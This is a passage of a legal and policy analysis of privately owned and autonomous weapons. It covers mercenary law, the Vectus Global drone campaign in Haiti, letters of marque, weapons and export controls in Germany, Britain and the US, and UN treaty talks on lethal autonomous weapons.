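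Mercenary status would also make little difference to the operator. A civilian who fights can be prosecuted for killing soldiers, so the operator could face a murder charge whether or not he met the six conditions. A mercenary also loses prisoner-of-war status, but the enemy is unlikely to capture an operator who works from an office in a neutral country. Robots have no prisoner-of-war status, so an enemy could dismantle any it captured.

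### Is switching a fleet on direct participation?

Direct participation in hostilities matters well beyond Article 47, because it also decides when a civilian loses protection from attack. The most detailed account is guidance that the ICRC published in 2009. It is not binding, and some governments dispute parts of it. An act counts as direct participation if it meets three tests:

- It is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that are protected from attack.
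- It causes that harm directly, in one causal step, or is an integral part of a specific coordinated operation that does.
- It is meant to support one party to the conflict against another.

Switching on combat robots and sending them towards enemy soldiers very likely meets all three criteria, even if the first shot comes six hours later and hundreds of miles away, at a target the software picked and the operator never saw. The guidance largely supports this conclusion, because it treats mines, booby traps and timed devices as direct causes of harm despite the delay.

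The programmer has a better defence. Under the guidance, assembling a bomb in a workshop is not direct participation, but planting or detonating it is. Writing general targeting software resembles assembling the bomb. Loading the description of a particular enemy unit the night before an attack would be different, because it would be part of a specific operation.

Autonomy makes it hard to say when participation ends. For remote-controlled weapons, the guidance limits participation to the immediate execution of the act and the preparations that form part of it. An operator who switched on the fleet and went home might therefore be a lawful target for only ten minutes, even if his robots fought for a week. If he kept watching and could call them back, the enemy could make a good argument that he was participating all week.

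The security company in the second test case would have a different problem if it moved its patrol robots to a war zone, because its control-room employee could not know in advance whether he would be taking part in the war. A guard who shoots looters is not taking part, while one who defends a weapons depot against enemy soldiers is. A human guard can usually see which he is doing, but the employee switches the robots on at dusk, before he knows who will come to the fence that night.

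### Vectus Global in Haiti

The best-documented recent case of a private company taking part in drone strikes is in Haiti, where armed gangs control much of the capital, Port-au-Prince. A government task force has attacked the gangs with explosive drones since 1 March 2025. The task force works with Vectus Global, a company run by Blackwater founder Erik Prince.

The terms of Erik Prince's contract in Haiti are unclear. The Irish Times' *A desperate Haiti turns to Erik Prince, Trump ally* (2025) reported in June that Prince had signed a deal to conduct lethal operations. In August, a source told the Associated Press that nearly 200 people from various countries would deploy under a one-year agreement (Fortune, 2025). Prince told Reuters that the deal was for ten years, and SOFX says it included a future role in collecting taxes on imports from the Dominican Republic. Haiti Libre's *Fritz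 Alphonse Jean denies any connection to Erik Prince's Vectus Global contract* (2025) reports that a former head of Haiti's transitional council then said he knew nothing of a ten-year contract.

It is also unclear who is in charge. Most accounts say Vectus supports the task force, but the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reports that the task force operates under the company's supervision. If the newspaper is right, the government has handed over supervision as well as labour and equipment.

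Human Rights Watch, the most widely quoted source for the death toll, counted at least 1,243 people killed by drones between 1 March 2025 and 21 January 2026. The dead included 43 adult civilians and 17 children, about 5 per cent of the total (The Express Tribune, 2026). That share depends on who counts as a gang member, which is hard to establish in neighbourhoods that gangs control. Il Post's *La campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang di Haiti* (2026) cites relatives and gang members who say the drones have killed hundreds of civilians. Gang members have reason to exaggerate the number, and the task force has reason to understate it.

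In one strike, on 20 September 2025, a drone exploded outside a recreational complex where a gang leader was giving presents to children. It killed ten people who were not in the gang, nine of them children, according to Human Rights Watch's account in Common Dreams.

Later figures suggest that fewer bystanders are being hit. The UN mission's *Quarterly Report on the Human Rights Situation in Haiti* (BINUH, 2026) counted at least 69 residents killed or injured by explosive drones from January to March 2026. For April to June, BINUH's *Haiti* (2026) counted nine people with no gang ties, six of them children. From July to September, drones killed at least four people and injured ten, according to Global Issues' *Haiti* (2026). An American official told Congress in July that the strikes had become "more and more discriminant". The figures are consistent with this, but the drop may also reflect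 gangs leaving some of the central districts where the task force struck most often.

*Inside Erik Prince's secretive operation taking on Haiti's gangs* (Paton Walsh and Hu, 2026) quotes a UN assessment that security operations helped stop the gangs from expanding in the capital. But the road north that Prince had promised to open within a year was still full of gang checkpoints after eighteen months.

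### The law that applies in Haiti

Small Wars Journal (2026) calls the company's staff "contracted mercenaries", and they would meet several of the six conditions. Many are foreigners, and the contract reportedly provides for "experienced fighters", according to JURIST's *Drone strikes put Haiti civilians at risk, rights group says*. They are still not mercenaries under Article 47, because Haiti is fighting gangs, not another state. The UN convention's second definition does not cover them either, because they are defending a government. El Salvador has also sent soldiers who use explosive drones in Haiti. These soldiers would not be mercenaries even in a war between states, because their own government sent them.

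The UN has concentrated on human rights law instead. In October 2025 its human rights chief, Volker Türk, said that most of the strikes were "likely unlawful", according to UNOG's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk’s Oral update*. In March 2026 his office said that some or even most of the company's drone and helicopter attacks could be called targeted killings because of the "predetermined, intentional, and deliberate use of lethal force" against people identified in advance. UNOG's *Haiti UN Human Rights report* adds that Haiti is accountable for its contractors' actions, that contractors must meet the same standards as the police, and that no judicial investigation appears to have begun.

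Under those standards, police may kill someone only when it is strictly necessary to protect life. Prince described a different aim to Paton Walsh and Hu, saying that wars are won by "taking significant numbers of enemy manpower off the battlefield". If the fighting amounts to an armed conflict within Haiti, the government could lawfully attack gang fighters without waiting for each one to threaten somebody. The gangs' weapons and territory give some support to classifying it that way. Even in an armed conflict, however, a strike likely to kill a crowd of children in order to reach one man would be unlawful.

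Vectus has faced little supervision under American law. In 2025 senators wrote that its drone operations "unquestionably" needed export licences, according to the Canada-Haiti Information Project's *Senators demand answers from Trump administration on ‘contradictory’ Haiti policies*. The head of the US embassy later told a Senate committee that the State Department had licensed the company. But Common Dreams reports that a State Department official told Reuters the US government had no oversight of Vectus's operations because the company was working for a foreign government. The licence therefore allowed Vectus to work in Haiti without requiring it to report whom its drones killed.

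### If the drones chose their own targets

Every drone in the Haiti campaign seems to have had a human pilot. Il Post describes a pilot in a closed headset who sees the view from the drone until it explodes, and Human Rights Watch, quoted by Caribbean News, says operators control the strikes remotely by live video. The deaths are therefore evidence about remote-controlled weapons, and they show that keeping a human in control of each strike does not make it lawful or protect bystanders.

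If Vectus switched to drones that selected their own targets, its staff would be no more likely to count as mercenaries, and Haiti would still be accountable for their actions. But it would be harder to prove that an individual had committed a crime. A pilot's video shows what he could see when he attacked, including any children nearby. With an autonomous drone, an investigator would have to find out who wrote the description of a target, who approved it and what they knew about its errors.

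Better recognition software would not solve the legal problem. UNICEF estimates that between 30 and 50 per cent of Haiti's gang members are minors, and Global Issues reports that at least 32 boys forcibly recruited by a gang died in fighting in August. Even if a drone correctly identified a 14-year-old with a rifle as a gang member, the legality of killing him under human rights law would still depend on whether he was endangering anyone's life at that moment and whether the police could arrest him instead.

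Autonomy would also remove a limit on the number of attacks. The task force had carried out more than 2,000 strikes by October 2026, according to Paton Walsh and Hu, and each one needed a pilot's attention. A company with autonomous drones could launch hundreds in a night with the same staff.

### Laws against private expeditions

National laws can cover private wars that the mercenary treaties do not. The US Neutrality Act dates from 1794, when Americans were joining France's war against Britain. Its current version, 18 U.S.C. 960, punishes anyone in the United States who starts, finances, prepares the means for or joins a "military or naval expedition or enterprise" against a country with which the United States is at peace. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. After a failed attack on the Gambian president's residence in December 2014, a Texas businessman who had helped pay for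 it pleaded guilty to conspiring to break this law.

Vectus does not appear to violate section 960 in Haiti, because the government there invited it. The section would very likely apply if rebels hired the company to overthrow that government.

A force of robots may not count as an expedition. In *Wiborg v. United States* (1896), a case about armed men who travelled to Cuba by steamer, the Supreme Court described an expedition as a journey by a body of persons with the character of soldiers. Merely shipping weapons abroad was not enough, and someone who sent three hundred combat robots would argue that he had done only that. Prosecutors could rely on the word "enterprise", which the Court considered slightly broader, but the Court associated that word with a "bold, arduous, and hazardous attempt", and sending robots involves little hazard for the sender.

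The third test case is easier in one respect, because the words "carried on from" the United States describe it well. Suppose the company had leased a thousand unarmed humanoids to customers in a foreign capital, and its engineers in Texas then sent an update that made the robots seize the parliament. The company would have shipped only household machines, but it would have prepared the means of attack in Texas and directed the attack from there. One person acting alone can commit the offence.

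Britain's Foreign Enlistment Act 1870 forbids British subjects to accept an engagement, without a licence, in the military service of a foreign state at war with a state friendly to Britain. It defines military service to include any employment "in or in connection with any military operation", which could cover someone operating drones remotely from Britain. The Act also forbids anyone to fit out an expedition against a friendly state from British territory. A court convicted Leander Starr Jameson of that offence in 1896, after he led several hundred armed men into the Transvaal. The penalty is up to two years in prison, and the expedition's arms, which could include robots, are forfeited to the state.

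The Act also covers equipping ships for a foreign state at war, because the Confederate raider *Alabama* had been built in Birkenhead. Its definition of a ship includes any craft made to move on or under the water and does not require a crew, so it would cover an autonomous attack boat but not a flying drone. Prosecutions under the Act have been extremely rare, which makes it a weak deterrent.

### Licensed private force at sea

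For centuries, states also licensed private warfare. A letter of marque allowed a shipowner to capture enemy merchant ships and distinguished him from a pirate. He had to bring each captured ship before a prize court. If the court found the capture lawful, he could sell the ship and cargo and share the money with his crew. Letters of reprisal had an older purpose. They let someone robbed by foreigners recover the loss by force, even in peacetime.

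The US Constitution gives Congress the power to "grant Letters of Marque and Reprisal" and forbids the states to do so. Congress last used the power on a large scale in the War of 1812, when about 500 American privateers put to sea. In 1856 the main European powers agreed in the Paris Declaration that "privateering is, and remains, abolished". The United States refused to join because it had a small navy and wanted the declaration to protect private property at sea as well. It still gave up the practice, and in its 1898 war with Spain it announced that it would not use privateers.

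Some members of Congress want to revive letters of marque against drug cartels. Representative Tim Burchett introduced a bill in February 2025 to let the president commission "privately armed and equipped actors", according to his office's *Burchett Introduces Bill to Authorize President Trump to Issue Letters of Marque* (2025). Senator Mike Lee introduced a Senate version that December, the *Cartel Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025* (2025), which is before Congress. According to Lee's press release on Capitol Releases, the holder of a letter could use "all reasonably necessary means" to seize cartel members and their property outside the United States, but would first have to post a security bond.

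Another 2025 bill, listed in WTFVote's *Cartel Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025* (2025), would do the same against scam farms. These bills have attracted more attention than support. As of June 2026, Congress Docket's *Cartel Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025* (2025) showed no action on Lee's bill beyond referral to a committee. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

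### A letter of marque for an autonomous craft

The Constitution does not limit letters of marque to crewed ships. The holder would be a person or company, and an autonomous drone or boat would be the holder's equipment, as a privateer's ship was. A letter might also help the holder under other federal laws, since a company could argue that the letter qualified it for the government-authority exception to the 1986 machinegun ban.

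The harder problem is that the bills authorise seizure, and an explosive drone of the kind used in Haiti cannot seize anyone. If it sank a smuggler's boat, it would leave no property for a court to examine. An autonomous boat could disable the smuggler's engine and wait alongside, but it could not easily accept a surrender or treat the wounded, so the company would probably need people nearby.

International law is a much larger obstacle. Sending armed craft into Mexico without its consent would violate the UN Charter, and the letter would make the United States responsible for what its holder did, because a state is responsible for the acts of people it empowers to use public authority. A private company would have no right to stop foreign ships even if, as supporters could argue, the Paris Declaration does not bind the United States and concerned captures in wars between states. Under the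 law of the sea, even a pirate ship may be seized only by warships, military aircraft, or other craft clearly marked as being on government service and authorised to seize it.

A foreign court might reject the letter of marque and treat the company's operators as pirates. Piracy law also assumes that there are people aboard. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines piracy mainly as violence by "the crew or the passengers" of a private ship or aircraft. An autonomous boat has neither, so prosecutors might have to rely on a provision on intentionally facilitating piracy, or charge the operators with murder or kidnapping.

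The old safeguards would also need changing. In 1812 Congress required a bond of $5,000 from each privateer, or $10,000 if the ship carried more than 150 men. Under that rule, an uncrewed warship would need only the smaller bond. Congress also required captains to keep a journal and give it to customs officials on their return. A modern law could base the bond on the number and power of the machines, and require their targeting logs instead of a journal.

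## Weapons of war: licences, export controls and treaties

A letter of marque would let a private owner fight with an armed ship or drone. Germany and Britain require private persons to have permission just to possess certain weapons, which each country lists. The United States also lists weapons of war, but uses its list to control exports and register makers, not to decide what people may own at home. All three lists mostly describe hardware, so whether they cover an armed robot usually depends on its gun.

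### Permission to possess in Germany and Britain

Germany's constitution lets people make, transport or trade weapons designed for war only with the federal government's permission. The War Weapons Control Act of 1961 implements this rule and lists the weapons it covers in an annex, including missiles, combat aircraft, tanks, machine guns, automatic rifles and flamethrowers. Nobody is entitled to a permit, and anyone who possesses a listed weapon without permission normally faces one to five years in prison.

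Germany's list of war weapons has no entry for autonomous weapons. It excludes hunting and sporting rifles, even semi-automatic ones, so a homeowner who mounted such a rifle over his garden would not need a war-weapons permit. He would still need a licence for the rifle under the ordinary Weapons Act, which also requires owners to lock guns away unloaded when they are not using them. Leaving a loaded rifle on its mount while he slept would very likely breach that storage rule.

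The security company's thirty patrol robots would probably not be on the list if they carried sporting rifles, because a light wheeled robot is unlikely to count as an armoured combat vehicle. If the company fitted machine guns instead, it would need a permit for the guns, regardless of what carried them. A drone that dives onto its target and explodes would probably count as a missile.

The German government can extend the list by regulation, with the consent of the upper house, as military technology changes. It could therefore add autonomous fighting systems without a new statute. But this power covers only things that can serve as a means of force in armed conflict between states, so it might not cover a robot that fires pepper balls at trespassers.

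In Britain, section 5 of the Firearms Act 1968 forbids people to possess, buy, make or sell "prohibited weapons" without a government minister's authority. These include handguns and any semi-automatic rifle that does not fire small .22 rimfire cartridges. The homeowner's rifle would therefore usually be illegal even without a camera attached. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, and for most prohibited guns a judge must impose at least five unless the circumstances are exceptional.

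Section 5 also prohibits any gun that can fire two or more shots "without repeated pressure on the trigger". A British owner who fitted a motor to the trigger of a lawful .22 rifle could argue that the motor presses the trigger repeatedly, much as American defendants have argued about machineguns. The argument matters less in Britain because it could help only the owner of a small-calibre gun.

Pepper spray falls under a separate part of section 5, which covers weapons that discharge a "noxious liquid, gas or other thing". In 1988 the House of Lords applied those words to the electric current from a stun gun. The ten patrol drones would therefore be illegal in Britain without authority, although pepper spray is legal to own in most of the United States.

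A British security company could ask the Home Office for permission to arm a robot with a prohibited gun. The department has authorised companies to carry such guns on British ships threatened by pirates, so it does not automatically reject private guarding as a reason. But officials would have to decide whether to trust a machine with a weapon they normally entrust only to trained guards. Under the Firearms Act 1968 they can attach conditions to the permission, and they could require a human to approve every shot.

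Neither country's list covers the unarmed humanoids or a targeting program sold by itself. The British Act treats some gun parts as firearms, including barrels and receivers, but not motorised mounts or computer files. Someone in Britain could therefore lawfully buy all the other components of a sentry gun, including the mount and the targeting software.

### Makers and exports under US law

The Arms Export Control Act lets the US president control weapons exports. Under that power the State Department keeps the United States Munitions List. Anyone in the business of making a listed article in the United States must register with the department, even if every customer is American. Under the regulations, making just one can count as being in the business. Exporting a listed article normally requires a licence, and a deliberate violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to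 $1 million.

The munitions list comes closer to describing a sentry gun than federal firearms law does. In 2020 the government moved most semi-automatic rifles to a less strict export list run by the Commerce Department, but it kept firearms "specially designed to integrate fire control, automatic tracking, or automatic firing" on the munitions list. A company that sold a complete sentry gun would very likely have to register, whether or not the gun was a machinegun. Attaching a targeting device to a rifle does not by itself count as integration, so a company that sold a clip-on mount would have a better case that its product is not on the list.

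A homeowner who built one sentry gun for his own garden would not be in business, so he would not have to register, nor would he need the State Department's permission to keep the gun. Whether he could own it would depend on other laws, such as the 1986 machinegun ban.

Armed drones and armed ground vehicles are also on the munitions list. The list includes flight control systems that let drones fly as a swarm or let armed drones coordinate their targeting. It is less clear whether a walking robot counts as a "vehicle". The list covers flamethrowers with an effective range of at least 20 metres, but the Thermonator robot dog's flame reaches only about nine metres, so that entry does not apply to it. An unarmed humanoid is an ordinary commercial product unless its maker designed it for military use. Its maker can export it to most countries without a licence, but not to embargoed countries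 or certain military users.

| Item | Germany: permission to possess | Britain: permission to possess | United States: makers and exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic sporting rifle in a sentry gun | Ordinary gun licence, not a war-weapons permit | Minister's authority, unless it is a .22 rimfire | On the munitions list if gun and targeting system form one weapon |
| Patrol robot with a machine gun | Permit for the gun | Minister's authority for the gun | On the munitions list |
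| Drone with pepper spray | Probably off the war-weapons list | Minister's authority | Unclear |
| Targeting software alone | Off the war-weapons list | Outside section 5 | On the munitions list if directly related to a listed weapon |
| Unarmed humanoid | Off the war-weapons list | Outside section 5 | Off the munitions list unless designed for military use |

### Sending software abroad

Under the US munitions rules, software directly related to a listed weapon counts as technical data. Emailing it to a customer in Brazil is an export, and so is showing it to a foreign engineer in Texas. Sending it from Texas to Ohio is not an export unless a foreign citizen receives it. Germany and Britain also control electronic transfers of military software, through export laws separate from their rules on possession.

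A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and a company can send them as a file. If a company trained a model to aim a listed sentry gun, the weights would very likely be technical data. The weights of a general model that recognises people in photographs would not be, because shops and carmakers use such models too. A buyer abroad could lawfully download the general model and finish training it there, where American law might not reach him.

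Export rules generally exempt publicly available information, but the State Department has maintained that this exemption does not allow people to publish controlled data without permission. In 2013 it ordered the group Defense Distributed to take down files for 3D-printed guns, which led to years of litigation. The Commerce Department now requires a licence to post files that a machine can use directly to make a gun's frame, but there appears to be no equivalent rule for files that enable automatic aiming.

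In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule to control exports of the weights of the most powerful unpublished models, but in May it announced that it would withdraw the rule. The rule would have been poorly suited to sentry guns because it depended on how much computing power was used to train a model, and software that can recognise a person takes very little to train.

The humanoid company might lease a thousand robots to customers in another country, having lawfully exported them from the United States as household machines. It would probably need a State Department licence for an update that enabled the robots to operate listed military weapons, because the update would be directly related to those weapons. It might not need one for an update that enabled them to seize and hold people, because no listed weapon is involved. Export law might therefore not cover the update that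 makes an unarmed fleet dangerous.

### The Arms Trade Treaty and diversion

More than 110 states have joined the Arms Trade Treaty, which has been in force since 2014. The United States signed it, but President Trump announced in 2019 that he would not seek ratification, and Russia has never signed. The treaty requires each member to run an export control system and to refuse exports in certain cases, such as when it knows the buyer would use the weapons for genocide.

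The treaty covers battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, missiles and their launchers, and small arms and light weapons. It does not mention autonomy. Large armed drones generally count as combat aircraft, but small ones and wheeled patrol robots have no category of their own. If the security company exported its robots with their rifles, the treaty would apply to the rifles as small arms, but not to the humanoids or to targeting software exported separately.

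Article 11 of the treaty deals with diversion. The treaty does not define the term, but it usually means that weapons end up with someone the exporting state did not approve. The exporting state must assess the risk of diversion before it authorises a sale and consider ways to reduce it. It can check the companies involved, require a certificate naming the final user, or refuse the export. A member that discovers a diversion must take appropriate measures, such as warning the countries affected.

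Diverting weapons to a private militia breaches the exporting state's conditions, but a sale that state approved is not diversion, even if the buyer is a private company. The Arms Trade Treaty has no general ban on arming non-state holders. India complained about this omission during the negotiations and abstained when the UN General Assembly adopted the text in 2013. The treaty's preamble accepts lawful private ownership of some weapons for sport and similar purposes. A government could therefore approve the sale of armed robots to a foreign warehouse owner if it found no serious risk of abuse.

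### The UN text on autonomous weapons

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its member states' expert group, the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 countries agreed to the report.

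The agreed definition covers a combination of weapons and technological components that operate together. The combination must be able to find, choose and attack a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. An earlier draft required the parts to be "functionally integrated" and did not mention loss of life in its main sentence.

According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair told delegates that this definition depends on what a system can do, not what its maker designed it for, and that the group had considered and rejected definitions based on purpose. A patrol robot with a rifle would therefore be a lethal autonomous weapon even if its owner had set it to fire only at people's legs. A robot with pepper spray might not be one, unless it could also kill.

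The chair also distinguished a class of targets from a specific group that people have picked out in advance, such as a particular enemy formation. A system is covered if its software chooses targets within a class. The sentry gun would meet this part of the definition because "intruders on the lawn" is a class. If its owner instead loaded photographs of three men he wanted dead, he could argue that he had chosen a specific group. That would be odd, since the second use is plainly worse, but the experts were thinking about soldiers attacking a known enemy unit.

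The lawyer Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that dropping "functionally integrated" may have made the definition much broader. In a network, one sensor may find a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it, and the nearest weapon may fire. Read literally, the new words could make every part of such a network a component of a weapon. In the warehouse, that might include ordinary security cameras if the armed robots could use their images. The chair said the change did not alter the meaning, a reading that would help someone who owned only the cameras.

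The group has followed what diplomats call a two-tier approach, which bans some weapons and limits the rest. In GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, the first tier would ban the use of systems that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or have effects that their users cannot anticipate and limit. The second would allow other systems if humans keep "context-appropriate" judgement and control over them. For example, states should limit the types of target and the area, duration and number of attacks, and ensure that someone can switch the system off in time.

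A sentry gun would meet some of the limits, since it covers one lawn and has an off-switch, but it would fail others, because it has no chain of command and its targets are not military.

Neither tier in the December draft bans a system merely because it targets people. The ICRC (2026) asked for a stricter first tier that would ban developing or using systems "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of people. That wording resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine and would also describe the sentry gun.

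### The decision of 21 November 2026

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, with no single power leading them, proposed full negotiations on a new protocol. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that they wanted 25 days of talks and a draft in 2027. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian diplomat, then suggested a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol at the end.

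On 21 November the convention's members gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia maintained that humanitarian law already governs such weapons. A campaign group counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

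The convention works by consensus, so that majority could not overrule the United States or Russia. The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a "significant achievement" but accepted that people might view it less favourably, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN secretary-general had wanted negotiations on an agreement to start by 2026. The same rule will apply in 2028, and a text that satisfies both countries may not be binding or may add little to existing law.

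Turkey had recorded its objections in September. It joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations and would not affect industrial development, and it said the text should not become the basis for a binding treaty. Turkey's position matters for private ownership because Turkish companies build and export armed drones, and under a voluntary text, national export law would govern whom they can sell to.

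### Whether the UN text covers private owners

The December draft mostly imposes duties on states and parties to armed conflicts. States must not make, stockpile or transfer systems that nobody could use lawfully, but the draft does not expressly require states to ban private ownership of them.

Under the draft's closest clause, states are to take "all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress" violations of international law involving these weapons "by persons or on territory under their jurisdiction". Those persons include homeowners and company directors, but the clause covers only such violations, and keeping a sentry gun in Ohio does not violate international law. If the gun killed a neighbour, Ohio's criminal courts would handle the case. The draft is also about armed conflict, and the convention does not apply to riots or isolated acts of violence.

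The rules would matter more to a private company in a war. Humanitarian law binds individuals as well as governments, as stated in the draft, so a contractor's engineer who directed autonomous robots at civilians could be committing a war crime. The clause would give his government a reason to investigate him, but it would not require his employer to get a licence before buying the robots.

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) calls for a broader treaty that would apply in peacetime policing as well as war. It would ban the development, production and use of systems that target people or operate without meaningful human control. The ban on production would directly affect private makers once governments put it into national law. But even this proposal concentrates on soldiers and police, and it would need a clause on private possession to cover a gun that someone had already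 built.

### How a treaty can bind private people

Countries that join a treaty can promise to punish private individuals and companies that do what it forbids. Each country then passes a criminal law, which its prosecutors enforce in the ordinary courts.

Article 9 of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines requires members to take legal measures, "including the imposition of penal sanctions", against prohibited activities by people under their jurisdiction. Britain's Landmines Act 1998 accordingly makes possessing such a mine a crime, punishable by up to 14 years in prison. The December draft on autonomous weapons has a clause very like Article 9 but leaves out the penal sanctions. Adding them would make the treaty much more useful against private owners, provided that it also banned weapons that such owners might have.

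A treaty modelled on the mine ban would still depend on governments staying in it. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have withdrawn from the mine ban since Russia invaded Ukraine, because they wanted mines for their own armies. The United States, Russia and China never joined. A treaty that restricted only private ownership would give governments less reason to leave.

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to prohibit people and companies from doing anything the treaty forbids states to do, and to punish their own nationals who do it abroad. Congress complied by making it a federal crime for anyone to possess or use a chemical weapon. Prosecutors used this law against Carol Anne Bond, whose husband was having an affair. Bond had spread irritating chemicals on the other woman's door handle, car and mailbox, and the woman burned her thumb.

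In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court threw out a chemical weapons conviction because Congress had not clearly shown that it meant the law to cover local assaults. Courts could read a federal law carrying out a robot treaty the same way. If a homeowner's sentry gun injured a burglar, a court might leave the case to the state unless Congress had plainly included such cases in the law.

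The UN Security Council can impose obligations on states without a treaty. In 2004, after investigators exposed a Pakistani scientist's network for selling nuclear technology, the Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every UN member to pass and enforce laws that bar non-state actors from making, possessing or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also guard and account for related materials and control their export.

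UN Security Council Resolution 1540 applies to the means of delivering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, including "unmanned systems" specially designed for the purpose. It therefore covers a private drone built to spray nerve agent, but not one armed with a rifle.

The resolution defines a non-state actor as someone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". If the Council used the same words for armed robots, the ban would not cover Ukraine's air-defence companies, because the air force authorises their work. The warehouse company would argue that its state guard licence also gave it lawful authority. Drafters would need to say whether an ordinary business licence is enough to confer that authority.

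### A similar rule for small autonomous weapons

In *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed that states apply this approach to large numbers of small autonomous weapons. He accepts that nobody can stop targeting code from spreading or people from building a few such weapons at home. He thinks a few would not differ much from the remote-controlled drones militant groups already use, although remote assassination could become a bigger problem.

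Russell is concerned about scale, because a small group with autonomous weapons would not need a pilot for each one. He points out that companies already fly more than 3,000 drones together in light shows. He expects that special chips could eventually shrink a lethal drone to a few centimetres, so that a million would fit in a shipping container. He argues that so many small weapons would together be a weapon of mass destruction.

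Russell would require makers of civilian drones to check who their customers are, restrict where the drones can fly, and build in hardware off-switches. He would have intelligence agencies look for people who accumulate parts or set up assembly lines. He also wants remote-controlled military weapons designed with no connection between the onboard computer and the firing circuit, so that a software change could not make them autonomous. This last measure addresses the gun whose owner can turn off the approval step in a menu. It would do little about the homeowner's rifle, because anyone can buy the motor that connects the computer to the trigger.

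He adds that controls on civilian drones would be pointless if arms makers sold finished weapons to non-state groups, citing the Kargu, a Turkish drone used in Libya in 2020 despite an arms embargo. The Kargu is an imperfect example, because the forces accused of using it were fighting for Libya's internationally recognised government. Export controls would have had to stop a sale to one side of a civil war rather than to a private buyer.

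The main objection to copying the nuclear rules is that robots are ordinary goods. Few people have a reason to own enriched uranium, only a few plants can make it, and inspectors can weigh it. Farmers, film crews and delivery firms buy drones, and inspectors may be unable to tell from the hardware which ones somebody will arm. Conroy (2024), in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, makes a related point about regulating autonomous weapons in general, saying they are "not one physical or chemical thing". Private companies also sell off-the-shelf drones that state and non-state forces use in war.

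The chemical weapons treaty is a better model than the nuclear one, because many dangerous chemicals are also ordinary goods. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics. The treaty counts any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder has it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Plants that make more than 30 tonnes of phosgene or a similar chemical a year must declare it, and those that make more than 200 tonnes may face international inspection.

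Applied to robots, this test would depend on both their number and their purpose. A light-show company could keep 3,000 drones because it uses them in its shows. The humanoid company could keep the 10,000 robots it leases to warehouses and households. A man who kept 10,000 robots and 10,000 rifles on a ranch would have to explain what they were for. This would resemble regulation by fleet size, except that large businesses could keep their fleets if the purpose was harmless.

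The comparison with chemical weapons is weakest on inspection. An inspector who finds the right amount of phosgene in the right tank has useful evidence, because the chemical does not change. A software update can change a robot's purpose overnight, so an inspector who counted robots would also need to know what software they ran and who could replace it. Companies would resist showing foreign inspectors their code, and in its September statement Turkey already ruled out any duty to share it. National regulators would probably have to check the software instead.

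A rule against private holders might still be easier to agree on than a rule for armies. In 2004 the Security Council's five permanent members voted to keep nuclear weapons away from private groups without giving up any of their own. Russell argues that the major powers have the same interest in keeping autonomous weapons from such groups. In 2017 the Council also condemned the flow of drones and their parts to Islamic State and al-Qaeda in Resolution 2370, treating an ordinary product as a security problem when the buyer was a terrorist group.

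The United States would be harder to persuade if the rule covered every private owner. At a UN conference on small arms in 2001, it opposed proposals to restrict civilian ownership of military weapons and to allow arms sales only to governments. Under the Supreme Court's 1957 decision in *Reid v. Covert*, a treaty cannot override constitutional rights, so it could not override the Second Amendment. American negotiators would probably accept a ban on swarms held by terrorists but ask for an exception for weapons that national law lets people own. That exception would leave each country to decide whether a homeowner may keep a sentry gun.
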